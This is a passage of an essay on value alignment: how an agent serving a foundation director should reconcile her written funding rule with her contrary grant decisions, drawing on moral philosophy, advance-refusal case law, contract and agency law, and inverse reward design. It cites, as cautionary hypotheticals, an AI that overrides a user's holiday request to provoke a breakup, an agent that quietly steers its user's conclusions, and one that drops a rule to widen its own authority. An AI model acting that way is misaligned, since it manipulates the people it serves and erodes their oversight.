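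The text might also describe how she likes to see herself rather than a rule she is committed to following. People like to think of themselves as rigorous, and a rule with "never" in it sounds rigorous. One way to check is to look for cases where she followed the rule even though she wanted to do otherwise. Suppose her notes show that she admired six of the new applicants she refused, and turned them down only because of their reserves. Those refusals are also conduct that supports the text. If she would have refused all 18 for other reasons, there is much less evidence that the rule ever constrained her.

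Even a rule that Lind wrote mainly to impress people can bind her. If donors gave money because the foundation had published the rule, she has some obligation to follow it, whatever she privately thinks.

### Letting principles and cases correct each other

Neither the rule nor the grant has to take full priority. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman argued that people justify rules of inference and particular inferences by adjusting them to each other. They change a rule if it permits an inference they refuse to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to change. John Rawls extended this to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), using the term *reflective equilibrium* for the end point, where a person's principles agree with their judgements about cases.

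The process doesn't have to preserve every past decision. Rawls wanted people to start from considered judgements, setting aside any judgements they made while upset or when they stood to gain from the answer. Lind stood to keep a friendship by making the original grant, so that decision would probably fail this test. But she has told the builder that she would do the same again now. That view deserves some weight, though she still has a friendship to keep.

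The builder could then suggest a revision and check it against Lind's other decisions. Suppose she says she trusted her friend because he had once kept another charity going through a shortage of money. The revision might allow thin reserves if the charity's leader has done this before. The builder finds that three of the 18 new applicants she refused also had leaders with such experience, and asks her whether she should have funded them.

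If she says yes, she has found an exception that she hadn't been applying but is willing to adopt. The second friend then qualifies only if his record is as good. If she says no, the exception just made favouring a friend sound respectable. She can then drop it and accept that the original grant was wrong, or openly defend favouring friends and rewrite the rule to allow it, which she has already said she doesn't want to do.

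A common objection is that the result depends on where the person starts. Lind might explain the grant away as a moment of weakness if she begins with the rule, or conclude that the rule was always too blunt if she begins with her friend's excellent programme. Either result could be consistent. *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay on aligning AI with people who have conflicting motives, makes the related point that a person's preferences and their preferences about those preferences can settle into many different stable combinations, possibly infinitely many.

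Whoever guides the process also influences the outcome. A language model that suggests the exceptions and chooses the comparison cases could lead Lind to an answer without stating anything false, and she might feel that she had worked it out herself.

Defenders can reply that a person should also consider serious alternatives to their starting principles, as Rawls recommended. Lind could go through the cases twice, some months apart, starting once from the rule and once from the grant, and choose some of the comparison cases herself. If she reaches the same answer both times, the starting point probably didn't determine it. If her answers differ, she has no settled view, and the builder shouldn't choose one just because it is easier to program.

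Dependence on the starting point is arguably less troubling here than in moral philosophy, where people want to know what is right. The builder only wants a view that Lind would recognise as her own, and more than one might qualify. But the agent still needs one of them to decide whether to pay or refuse.

### What a better-informed Lind would want

Peter Railton proposed another standard in *Moral Realism* (1986). His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise he is dehydrated and milk will make him worse. If he knew all the facts and reasoned without error, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead. For Railton, a person's good depends on what a better-informed version of that person would want the actual person to want.

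The wording matters for Lind because a version of her who knew everything wouldn't need a reserves rule. She would already know which charities would survive. But she might still want the actual Lind, who can't know this, to keep the rule. If four out of ten new grantees with thin reserves collapsed, and Lind was poor at judging which friends could manage money, the fully informed Lind would advise her to refuse. If friends' charities did much better than others, she might advise her to write a new exception. The builder can investigate some of these facts, such as what happened to similar charities, but can't consult the fully informed Lind.

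Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) takes the idea much further. He starts with someone who picks box A because they think it holds a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. They chose A, but in an obvious sense they want B. He proposed that a powerful AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. Yudkowsky meant this for humanity as a whole, so applying it to one foundation director departs from his text.

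Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution. Informed preferences work well when someone's preferences change because they learn something. But preferences also change when people drift, deliberately take up a new way of life, or adapt to bad circumstances, and the new preferences aren't necessarily better informed. Suppose that over ten years Lind has come to value loyalty more and impartiality less. Her younger and older selves could both know every relevant fact and still disagree about the second friend.

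Another danger is that the agent will replace her view with its own. *The self-unalignment problem* describes a hypothetical user who asks an AI to find a good holiday destination for them and their partner. The AI predicts that, after years of reflection, the user would realise the couple should break up, so it books somewhere horrible to start an argument between them. Even if its prediction is correct, the AI has overridden the user's request.

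An agent could treat Lind the same way. It might decide that a wiser Lind would care less about her friends, or less about rules, and act on that while claiming to represent her. A defender of informed preferences can reply that the agent should correct only mistakes she would readily acknowledge, such as a misread balance sheet. That is sensible and close to the diamond example, but the conflict over her friend didn't come from a mistake of that kind, so this safer version doesn't resolve it.

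### People who aren't aligned with themselves

*The self-unalignment problem* argues that the difficulty starts with the usual picture of alignment, in which an AI system should do what a person wants. The essay describes a person as a set of parts that share a view of the world but have different goals, along with some process that turns those goals into actions. "What the person wants" could then mean the action this process produces, the parts' separate goals, or the result of a better compromise among them.

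Each reading can go wrong. If someone asks for help being more productive, an AI that follows only the request might make them care less about their friends, family and hobbies, which would serve the part of them that made the request at the expense of the rest. The holiday example shows the opposite problem, where the AI overrides the request to try to satisfy the person's hidden parts.

Part of Lind might want to be loyal to her friend, and another part might want to be careful with the foundation's money. Whether an agent copies the grant or enforces the rule, it accepts how she resolved that conflict on one occasion, either when she made the grant or when she wrote the rule. A compromise, such as introducing the friend to a different funder, might satisfy both motives better, but it could just as easily favour whichever motive is easier to score.

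The essay offers no complete solution. It says coherent extrapolated volition aims at the right problem but is far from anything an engineer could implement. Its most useful warning for a builder is that an agent with no explicit way to handle inner conflict could do almost anything. If Lind's agent has only her rule and some notes from past grants in its context, its decision may depend on which notes its search happened to find.

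Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI serving one person should follow standards appropriate to its role, because preferences are neither the source of values nor what makes a choice right. A general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, which would admit when it is unsure what the person wants or when a choice is hard. It would also respect the person's deeper values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and consider other people affected by its actions. The assistant would still have to learn Lind's preferences, but it would not rely on them alone to decide how to help her.

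*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) compares nurses, whose training may emphasise holistic care and advocacy for patients, with physicians, who may focus more on diagnosis and treatment. An AI that averaged their preferences could lose what each role requires. Lind also has two roles, as a friend and as someone who gives away other people's money. Loyalty is admirable in a friend, but the second role gives her duties to donors and to applicants who don't know her. By that standard, she shouldn't have decided the first friend's application alone, whatever her decision was, and the agent should send the second friend's application to a colleague who doesn't know the applicant.

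This answers the second application well. But if the standards of a good foundation director settled everything, Lind's own principles and decisions would hardly matter, and an agent built on any competent director's principles would do just as well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to agree on such standards, which would limit how far one builder could impose a personal view. A small foundation may have no agreed standard for thin reserves, though it probably has one for conflicts of interest.

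The positions lead to different actions on the second friend's application:

| Position | What the agent should do | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct governs | Fund it if friends' charities are a separate kind of case; otherwise refuse | How the builder describes the options |
| Text governs | Refuse | Evidence that Lind never meant the rule as a commitment |
| Reflective equilibrium | Refuse, unless he meets an exception that Lind would also apply to strangers | The order in which she considers the cases |
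| Informed preferences | Follow what a better-informed Lind would advise | What happens to similar charities, and how well she judges friends |
| Standards of the role | Pass it to someone with no tie to the applicant | What the foundation and those it affects agree on |

### Defaults for predicting, advising and deciding

None of these positions is convincing enough to apply to every agent, but the builder can still choose a sensible default for each of the three jobs, because they require different things from Lind's text and record.

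If the agent's job is to predict what Lind will do, her conduct should govern, and the text should count only as evidence. Lind funded one friend's charity, funded it again when it was disguised, and says she would do so once more. The agent should forecast that a grant to the second friend is fairly likely, with a wide margin of error because it has seen only one such case. Frankfurt's and Railton's arguments are irrelevant to this prediction.

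This default preserves Lind's favouritism, and her staff could mistake a forecast for permission. If the agent predicts a 70% chance that she will say yes, someone may start preparing the payment. The forecast can also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that common training methods capture people's preferences at the time of data collection, and the model keeps following those preferences as its users change. If Lind resolves next month to stop funding friends, a model trained on her old decisions will go on making the same forecasts.

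An advising agent should present the text as Lind's stated policy, mention any relevant departure, and leave the conflict unresolved. If a staff member asks about the second friend, the agent could explain that the rule forbids the grant, that Lind once funded a friend's charity in similar circumstances, and that she has declined to make this an exception. If Lind asks, the agent should show her the rule and the earlier grant, and help her compare the case with those of the strangers she refused. This follows Sen's advice to learn from discussion as well as choices, and gives Lind a chance to reach her own reflective equilibrium.

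People who want a quick answer will find this unsatisfying, and some staff who hear about an exception may start looking for reasons to use it. The agent would also tell staff about a decision that could embarrass Lind, so she should know in advance what it will disclose and to whom. If she limits disclosure to herself, her staff will get simpler advice that is less faithful to how she actually decides.

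An agent that makes decisions should follow the text when it really conflicts with Lind's conduct, until she changes the text. The agent shouldn't pay the second friend because of the first grant. Since the application also involves a conflict of interest, it should go to a colleague, who would apply the rule as written. The main reason to follow the text is that Lind can correct it whenever she likes, and the correction will cover every later case. She can't easily object to a pattern the agent has inferred from her past decisions, because she may not even know about it. Her past conduct should override the current text only if she rewrites the text to match.

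The default depends on the text being up to date and on Lind not having written it only for an audience. If either is in doubt, the builder should settle it with her before the agent decides anything under the rule. Some legal rules let later conduct override a written agreement, but an agent that did this on its own would have to judge which of her lapses Lind had meant as amendments.

Following the text does less harm when the builder has studied the departures carefully. Under Lind's original rule, the agent would have refused all nine charities she funded. If the rule is revised to allow thin reserves for existing grantees, the agent would refuse only one of the nine, the friend's charity. That charity may have been excellent, and the next one refused may be too, so the agent should regularly give Lind a list of the applicants it has turned down under the rule.

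## What law and medicine do when conduct contradicts a written instruction

Courts regularly deal with people and companies whose conduct contradicts something they wrote. For example, a patient refuses a treatment in writing and later seems to accept it, or a company tolerates for years something its contract forbids. English medical law, American commercial law and the American law of agency set different conditions for letting conduct override the text.

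### Refusing treatment in advance

In England and Wales, adults can refuse a treatment in advance, in case they later lose the mental capacity to decide about it. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* calls this an advance decision. If it is valid and covers the treatment, doctors must follow it as if the patient had just refused in person, even if the patient will die. It cannot be used to demand treatment.

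Under section 25(2), an advance decision becomes invalid if the person withdraws it while they still have capacity, or later signs a lasting power of attorney that lets someone else decide about the same treatment. It also becomes invalid under section 25(2)(c) if the person has "done anything else clearly inconsistent with the advance decision remaining his fixed decision". A refusal of life-sustaining treatment has to be in writing, signed and witnessed, but the person can withdraw it just by saying so.

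The word "remaining" in the 2005 Act suggests that only conduct after the refusal counts. Before Ms T signed her written refusal, she had several times refused a blood transfusion in an emergency and then accepted one (2004 case, The National Archives). On this reading, those changes of mind wouldn't show that she had abandoned the refusal. Lind's nine grants would similarly count against her reserves rule only if she made them after writing it.

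Judges let conduct cancel a refusal even before the Act. In *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* (2003), a young woman known as AE had signed a standard form refusing blood transfusions absolutely and irrevocably. She was then a Jehovah's Witness, and the denomination rejects transfusions. She later converted to Islam. 39 Essex Chambers' *Advance Decisions* (2012) recounts that Mr Justice Munby found her conversion had revoked the refusal, because the refusal was based on her former faith. He also held that nobody can make an advance refusal irrevocable, or bind themselves to revoke it only in writing. Anyone relying on the document had to prove that it still applied, and he resolved any doubt in favour of preserving life.

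One act was enough in AE's case because everyone could see what her refusal depended on. If Lind's text gives no reason for the reserves rule, nobody will notice when the reason no longer applies.

### The case of Mrs W

*Re PW* (2021) was harder, because the patient hadn't left her religion. Mrs W, who was 80 and had Alzheimer's disease, had been a Jehovah's Witness for most of her adult life. She was in hospital with severe anaemia after bleeding from a stomach tumour. Another bleed would almost certainly kill her without a transfusion, but if she had the transfusion, she could have treatment and might live another five to ten years.

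On 17 September 2021, the hospital discovered that she had signed an advance refusal in 2001. It ruled out other people's blood "under any and all circumstances", even if her life was in danger, and was supposed to stay in force until she revoked it in writing. Mr Justice Poole heard the case by telephone that night.

Mrs W had never withdrawn the refusal, and had attended religious meetings until very recently. But she hadn't reviewed it in 20 years, and her four children didn't know it existed. In August 2020 she gave them a lasting power of attorney over her health and welfare, but withheld authority over life-sustaining treatment. She left them no instruction about blood, even though they were openly hostile to her religion. She also told them she would want doctors to resuscitate her, and in 2021 she had a mistaken "do not resuscitate" notice removed from her records, again without mentioning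 blood.

At 3 pm on the day of the hearing, a consultant geriatrician asked the patient whether she would have a transfusion if it would save her life. She said she would, "if it was clean blood", meaning blood free from disease. He returned 30 minutes after that conversation ended, and she refused. When he told her that she would die, she replied, "In that case, I'll die", and said she had made her peace with Jehovah.

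In his notes from that afternoon, the geriatrician concluded that, on balance, she had the capacity to refuse. By the time he gave evidence he had changed his mind, because her second set of answers now seemed formulaic to him, while in the first conversation she had appeared to be thinking. Poole accepted this and found that she lacked capacity, so the 2001 refusal would decide the matter if it was still valid.

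Poole then interpreted section 25(2)(c) almost word by word. "Done" includes what someone says as well as what they do. "Clearly" means that a court shouldn't strain to find an inconsistency, and an arguable one isn't enough. "Fixed" makes the refusal easier to defeat, because wavering may show that a decision is no longer fixed even if the person hasn't settled on the opposite. He also noted that withdrawing a refusal or granting a power of attorney requires capacity, but section 25(2)(c) doesn't mention it. He therefore counted conduct from before and after Mrs W lost capacity. The hospital trust had to prove its case on the balance of probabilities.

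Poole found the power of attorney clearly inconsistent with a fixed refusal. The 2001 document refused blood for any purpose, but the later power of attorney let her children consent to transfusions that weren't life-sustaining. He found her request about resuscitation and her 3 pm answer inconsistent with the refusal too. He reasoned that even if her two answers that afternoon had equal weight, she could hardly be said to have a fixed decision. Taking everything together, he ruled the refusal invalid.

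That left him to decide what was in her best interests, a test that includes a patient's past and present wishes. He concluded that her wish to live was stronger than any remaining objection to blood, and authorised the transfusion.

Some of this reasoning is open to doubt. According to the standard power of attorney form, most people leave its instructions page blank, so Mrs W's blank page is weak evidence that she had changed her mind. If she still held to her written refusal, she had a good reason not to let her children decide about life-sustaining treatment. Wanting resuscitation also doesn't imply wanting blood. She had refused a transfusion when the surgeon and another geriatrician asked her, and Poole recorded those refusals but didn't discuss them when he weighed her answers. But he had only a few hours and limited evidence, which he acknowledged was mixed.

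### Conduct after someone loses capacity

The main objection to Poole's reading is that an advance refusal takes effect only after its author has lost capacity. If what they say after that can cancel it, the refusal may fail in exactly the situation they wrote it for. Ruck Keene's *Advance Decisions* (2026) describes a narrower reading, under which only conduct before the loss of capacity counts. On this reading, someone who could have withdrawn a refusal and didn't is relying on it to apply after they lose capacity.

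The narrower reading gives doctors a clear rule, but they might have to withhold treatment from a patient who is begging for it. A commentary on the ruling, Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Advance decisions, Jehovah's Witnesses*, defends Poole's approach as right both legally and ethically. It also warns that advance refusals may be more "brittle" than people realise, and recommends including a statement of values to guide whoever has to decide if the refusal fails.

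Before *Re PW*, Christie's *Advance decisions, dementia and subsequent inconsistent behaviour* (2019) called the law unclear and asked for new wording. Her example is someone who refuses life-saving cancer treatment in advance if they ever have dementia, because they would find life with dementia intolerable. Years later they have both dementia and cancer, and seem content in a care home. Philosophers disagree about whether the earlier person has authority over the later one. The legal test doesn't easily settle whether the refusal still holds, because someone can enjoy daily life without wanting cancer treatment.

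In *Re QQ* (2016), Mr Justice Keehan thought that contrary views a patient had expressed "recently and fleetingly" wouldn't by themselves have invalidated an earlier refusal of treatment. But Ruck Keene points out that patients can't protect a refusal by telling doctors to ignore their later behaviour. A woman with severe anorexia tried this in *A Local Authority v E* (2012), and the judge indicated that he would have held the instruction invalid.

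Poole kept to his interpretation in *Re AB* (2025), and none of the parties challenged it. AB, a 43-year-old man, had apparently signed a living will refusing treatment about a month before a cardiac arrest left him with severe brain damage. He sometimes smiled when his fiancée or relatives were with him. Poole held that this wasn't inconsistent with the refusal, because AB could no longer have thoughts about it. He found the refusal valid and applicable, but left the question of whether AB had signed the living will to a later hearing.

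Wrongly setting aside a refusal can also do serious harm. According to Ruck Keene, a hospital gave Brenda Grant artificial nutrition and hydration for 22 months against the terms of her advance decision. The hospital later paid her family £45,000.

### Contracts and repeated conduct

American commercial law ranks text and conduct explicitly. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law that US states have adopted, with variations, for sales of goods and some other transactions. Section 1-303 deals with four sources of evidence about what an agreement means, listed here from strongest to weakest:

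1. *Express terms* are what the parties wrote or said they agreed.
2. A *course of performance* is how they have repeatedly carried out this particular contract, if one side knew what the other was doing, had a chance to object, and accepted it.
3. A *course of dealing* is how they behaved in earlier transactions with each other.
4. A *usage of trade* is a practice so regular in their trade or region that they could expect it to apply.

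A court first tries to read all four as consistent. Suppose a contract requires delivery "on Friday" and the buyer has accepted ten deliveries at 6 pm. Those deliveries are evidence that "Friday" includes the evening. If the contract requires delivery "by noon on Friday", no reasonable reading fits both the express term and the 6 pm deliveries, so the express term prevails.

However, the same section lets a course of performance show that someone has waived or modified a term. The buyer who accepted ten evening deliveries without complaint may therefore be unable to reject the eleventh for being late. Courts use the ranking to decide what the contract means, and waiver to decide whether the buyer can still enforce the deadline. In a sale of goods, section 2-209 generally lets the buyer restore the deadline for future deliveries by giving reasonable notice, unless the supplier has relied on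 the waiver in a way that would make this unjust.

Lind's grants aren't sales of goods, so these rules apply to her only by analogy. Her nine grants resemble a course of dealing more than a course of performance, since she made them before the agent started work. They would therefore rank below her text. A course of performance would have to come from the agent's own work. If the agent funded several charities with five months of reserves, and Lind looked at each grant and let it stand, that would be some evidence that she had relaxed the rule. Her silence would not be evidence of this if the agent only saved its reports in a folder she never opened.

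The number of decisions also matters. Eight grants to existing grantees could be a pattern that Lind accepted, but the single grant to her friend's charity isn't a repeated course of conduct.

### What an agent may treat as authorised

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published by the American Law Institute in 2006, summarises US agency law. It isn't a statute, but courts often follow it. Under section 2.02, an agent has authority to do what the principal's words and conduct indicate, along with whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. This authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's words, conduct and objectives when deciding how to act. An agent who knows what the principal meant must go by that meaning, even if a stranger would read the words differently.

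A principal's past acquiescence can therefore change what an agent can reasonably believe. Suppose Lind lets an employee approve expenses of up to $500. The employee approves four claims of about $600, and Lind reads each one and pays it without comment. The employee could reasonably conclude that she doesn't mind small overruns, though not that a $5,000 claim would be fine. If Lind then repeats that the limit is $500, the employee can no longer rely on her earlier silence.

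Lind's nine grants are different because she made those decisions herself. A director can occasionally bend a rule and still want her staff to follow it strictly. She may trust her own judgement more than theirs, or think an exception is safe only if she is accountable for it. So even if her record proves that she makes exceptions for friends, it doesn't show that she has authorised anyone else to make them. This is a good reason for a deciding agent to follow her text, even if it could predict her exceptions perfectly.

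The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so an AI agent isn't an agent in this legal sense. A builder can still use the standard of reasonable interpretation, but the foundation can't avoid responsibility by arguing that its software misunderstood Lind.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

Many patients never write an advance refusal, and some refusals turn out to be invalid, as Mrs W's did. Relatives often have to help work out what the patient would have wanted, and they aren't very good at it. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in 2006 and found that surrogates, the people who decide for patients, correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68% of the time.

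Some researchers proposed using demographic data to make these predictions. Critics objected that the wishes of similar people don't show what this patient values or why. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues suggested a *personalised patient preference predictor*, or P4, to meet that objection. The P4, the medical version of a predicting agent for Lind, would be a language model further trained on material from the patient's own life. Surrogates would use its predictions to help them decide.

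Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if a patient's digital records contain relevant evidence about their treatment preferences, the P4 is unnecessary because the surrogate could use that evidence directly. Without such evidence, Marchegiani argues, the model has nothing suitable to learn from, so its predictions are unhelpful.

This is a serious problem for a model trained on somebody's old emails about holidays and invoices. But the dilemma seems less strict than it sounds, because relevant evidence can exist and still be hard to use. A surrogate at a hospital can't read 20 years of messages, and several weak hints might be useful together. A search tool that finds the relevant passages might be enough, though, and the surrogate could check its results much more easily than a model's prediction.

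The P4's proponents have replied to their published critics. They accept that some objections have weight, but do not see these as reasons against developing it. They think the objections call for careful design, regulation and further philosophical work.

NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a version under development in Singapore that could avoid the problem of irrelevant records because it collects evidence about treatment directly. People respond to structured scenarios, and the system learns how their priorities change with the circumstances. However, patients have to take part while they still can, and at that point they could also write an advance decision.

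A P4 would also need testing on real patients, and a small test wouldn't show much. Suppose a model predicted the choices of 12 patients with an average accuracy of 80%. Each patient would make up more than 8% of the sample, so one unusual person could noticeably change the result. Asking each patient more questions wouldn't solve this, because it would reveal more about the same 12 people. If accuracy varied between patients with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 95% margin of error would be

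$$2.2 \times \frac{15}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 9.5$$

percentage points. The true average could then plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. The lower end would be only slightly better than the surrogates in the 2006 review, and even that comparison would be unreliable unless the patients and questions were similar.

Language models have had modest results on related tasks. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices*, GPT-4 predicted the choices of simulated patients with about 70% accuracy. In a test that varied the number of sample answers, its accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

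*Who Gets the Kidney* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of a person's own decisions about who should receive a kidney. The examples did little or nothing to systematically improve the models' predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained separately on each person's examples reached 82% accuracy, or 76% when people could also express indecision, so the examples contained useful information that the language models didn't use. A builder can't assume that Lind's agent will learn her preferences just because her past decisions are in its context.

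Even a very accurate P4 wouldn't settle a case like Mrs W's, because section 25(2)(c) depends on what the patient has done, and a model's forecast isn't an act of the patient. A court might use the forecast as evidence of her wishes after finding her refusal invalid, but it would be odd to use the forecast to reach that finding.

### What a builder can borrow

The three rules agree about the second friend's charity, which is new to the foundation and has four months of reserves:

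| Source of the rule | Conduct that can override the text | Result for the second friend |
|---|---|---|
| Advance refusals | Anything clearly inconsistent with the text remaining the person's fixed decision | Probably refuse, since Lind kept to the rule for 18 of 19 new applicants |
| Commercial contracts | Repeated conduct that the other side knew about and accepted | Refuse, since one grant isn't a course of performance |
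| Agency | Conduct that makes it reasonable for the agent to believe it has authority | Refuse, since Lind's own exception didn't authorise the agent to make one |

They would differ more on Lind's original rule, before she added the exception for existing grantees. Poole thought wavering could show that a decision was no longer fixed, and nine departures in 30 cases might count as that kind of wavering. The contract rule would still put her text first, unless her conduct amounted to a waiver. A builder who adopts the word "fixed" from the medical rule will therefore get an agent that drops principles quite easily. It is safer to adopt the word "clearly" and Poole's requirement that whoever wants to set the text aside must prove that it should be.

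An agent can also give some weight to a written instruction that isn't binding. Mrs W's refusal no longer bound anyone, but Poole still had to consider it when he decided what was best for her. If Lind's rule doesn't fit a case, the agent should still take it into account. Her reasons for the rule may help, so the advice to add a statement of values applies to her too.

Expiry dates on written instructions need care. Ruck Keene describes a patient with motor neurone disease, XB, whose advance refusal was on a form with a "valid until" box. A professional had filled in a date without discussing it with him. The case reached court only days before that date, by which time XB could no longer make a new refusal. The judge ruled that he had never agreed to the time limit. Someone should ask Lind to review her principles on a set date, but a rule shouldn't lapse just because she missed the review.

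Other parts of these rules need a court. In *Re PW*, a lawyer for the Official Solicitor, who represents people without capacity, argued that Mrs W's refusal should stand. The judge could question the doctor who had changed his mind, and published reasons that others could criticise. An agent that decides on its own that Lind has abandoned a rule has none of these checks. It would also be deciding how much authority it has, since dropping the rule lets it do more. The builder could use a second model to generate arguments for keeping the rule, but the first would still not be a suitable judge.

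The Act also lets doctors continue life-sustaining treatment until the court rules, which is the safe option because death is irreversible. Grant decisions have no option that is as clearly safe. Withholding money is usually easier to reverse than paying it, but a charity that can't pay its staff this month may not survive the delay.

The biggest difference is that Lind can answer for herself. Poole had to reconstruct Mrs W's wishes from a power of attorney, a hospital notice and two short conversations because she could no longer settle the matter. While Lind is available, the agent has no good reason to rely on her old grants instead of asking her. If she dies or becomes too ill to answer, the foundation will need someone authorized to decide whether her rule still holds, and she should name that person in the text while she can.

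## Combining the two sources in one estimate

In each of those cases, a court had to decide whether a written instruction still applied. A builder who only wants to know what Lind values doesn't have to choose between her text and her decisions. Both are evidence of her values, so the builder can estimate those values from the two together. A predicting agent can use that estimate directly. A deciding agent should still follow the text where it clearly applies, but it also needs some idea of what Lind values for cases the text doesn't cover.

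### Which cases the author had in mind

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function for the grass and dirt she expects the robot to meet, but it then comes across lava. Her function has no sensible value for lava, so a robot that simply maximises the function may drive into the lava.

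*Inverse reward design* treats the formula as evidence of what the designer wants. The method assumes that she was more likely to write a formula if it would produce good results in the situations she had in mind:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto e^{\,k\,V(\tilde w,\,w)}$$

Here *w* is the set of weights that represents what she really wants, and *w̃* is the set she wrote down. *V* is how well a robot that follows *w̃* would do in those situations, scored by *w*, and *k* is how good she is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible *w*. A designer who hates lava and one who doesn't mind it could both have written *w̃* with equally good results, since neither expected any lava. So *w̃* doesn't show whether she minds lava, and a robot that uses this method stays uncertain about it.

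Lind's rule may have a similar gap. If none of the charities she was thinking of had a guarantor, she would have written the same rule whether she dislikes thin reserves themselves or the collapses they lead to. The rule is then strong evidence that she would refuse an ordinary charity with four months of reserves, but weak evidence about one with a guarantor. The builder can make this distinction only by finding out which charities she had in mind.

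Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a simulated robot choose the route with the best result under the worst plausible reward function. It avoided lava that a robot that followed its reward function literally drove through. But the same caution would make it avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a pot of gold. In the earlier guarantor example, making the grant is worth one point if Lind cares about collapses and minus one if she cares about reserves, while refusing is worth zero either way. An agent that plans for the worst case will refuse even if it is 90% sure that she cares about collapses.

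The task became much harder when a program first sorted the terrain into familiar types, because it could mistake lava for the target. Lind's builder could create the same problem by reducing each application to a few tick-boxes, none of which covers guarantors. The method also assumes that the designer's mistakes are random. A rule that Lind wrote to impress donors would be wrong in a consistent direction, which the method doesn't allow for.

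Writing separate rules for separate situations can reduce the gaps. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a designer writes one reward function for each environment, and a program looks for the true weights that would best explain all of those functions. Lind could write one reserves rule for emergency appeals and another for research institutes, instead of looking for wording that suits both.

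*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) extends inverse reward design to ordinary language. It compares instructions, which name an action, with descriptions, which state how good or bad a feature is. An expert taking a beginner mushroom-picking can point at a mushroom and tell them to pick it, or can explain that green ones tend to be tasty. In simulations, instructions worked better when the listener had only the current choice to make, and descriptions worked better when it had to make many more choices alone. This is another reason to include the purpose of Lind's rule in her text, especially if the agent will work with little supervision.

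### One formula for words and actions

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put words and actions into a common form. They treat each piece of evidence as a choice from a set of options, and connect each option to the behaviour it would lead to:

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\,k\,r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\,k\,r(\psi(c'))}}$$

The person chose *c*, and *c′* runs through everything they could have chosen. The function *ψ* turns an option into behaviour, which the reward function *r* can score. With two options, this is the earlier formula for noisy choice. For Lind, it could cover at least three kinds of evidence:

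| Evidence | Her options | What each option leads to |
|---|---|---|
| A past decision | Fund or refuse | The grant or the refusal |
| A written rule | All the rules she could have written | The decisions an agent would make under that rule |
| Letting the agent's grant stand | Stop it or do nothing | No payment or a payment |

The wordings Lind rejected matter as much as the one she chose. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still, but it can infer that the person wants something else, because someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. Similarly, Lind wrote "never" when she could have written "normally avoid", which suggests that she meant to allow no exceptions. That inference fails if she copied the sentence from a handbook without considering other wording. Jeon and colleagues warn that a program can easily be wrong about which options a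 person had when nobody has listed them, and that a wrong model of the person can lead to a worse reward function than a designer would write by hand.

The program combines pieces of evidence by multiplying their probabilities. This is valid only if the pieces are independent once Lind's values are known, which is doubtful. She may have written the rule because she regretted some of the nine grants, and one board member may have been responsible for several of them.

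Multiplication also favours whichever source has more items. Suppose Lind is 100 times as likely to write the rule if she is strict about reserves as if she is lenient, while each of the 30 low-reserve decisions is, on average, 1.2 times as likely if she is lenient. Multiplying 1.2 by itself 30 times gives about 237, so the record outweighs the rule. If the 30 decisions contain only as much information as 20 independent ones, the figure drops to 38 and the rule outweighs the record. The builder can also give each source its own *k*. Lind's self-agreement rate gives a rough value for her decisions, but no comparable measurement exists for a rule she wrote once.

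A person's words can add information to the choice they accompany. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022), pairs of people played a game in which one asked the other to book a flight. Someone who picks an expensive JetBlue flight might like JetBlue or expensive flights. If they call it "the JetBlue flight", they probably care about the airline. A model that learned from both the wording and the flight was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that used the words only to work out which flight the player meant. However, the researchers assigned each player a set of preferences to communicate, so the players' words and choices had little reason to conflict.

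### When one source is confidently wrong

Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked at what happens when the sources do conflict. For Lind's true weights, *θ*, Bayes' rule is

$$p(\theta \mid \text{text}, \text{record}) \propto p(\theta)\; p(\text{text} \mid \theta)\; p(\text{record} \mid \theta)$$

Suppose Lind could be strict, moderate or lenient about reserves, and the builder starts with no view about which. With some invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

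| Lind's true view | Probability of her text | Probability of her record | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.9 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 84.7% |
| Lenient | 0.00001 | 0.9 | 0.000009 | 7.6% |

Either source alone would give the moderate view a probability of about 1%. Together they make it the clear favourite.

The arithmetic is correct, and if both models of Lind are right, she is probably a moderate. But it's more likely that one of the models is wrong, perhaps because she wrote the text for donors or because somebody else pushed the grants through. The low values in the product column are a sign of this, since even the best explanation gives the evidence a probability of only one in 10,000. Rescaling the products to add up to 100% hides how low they are.

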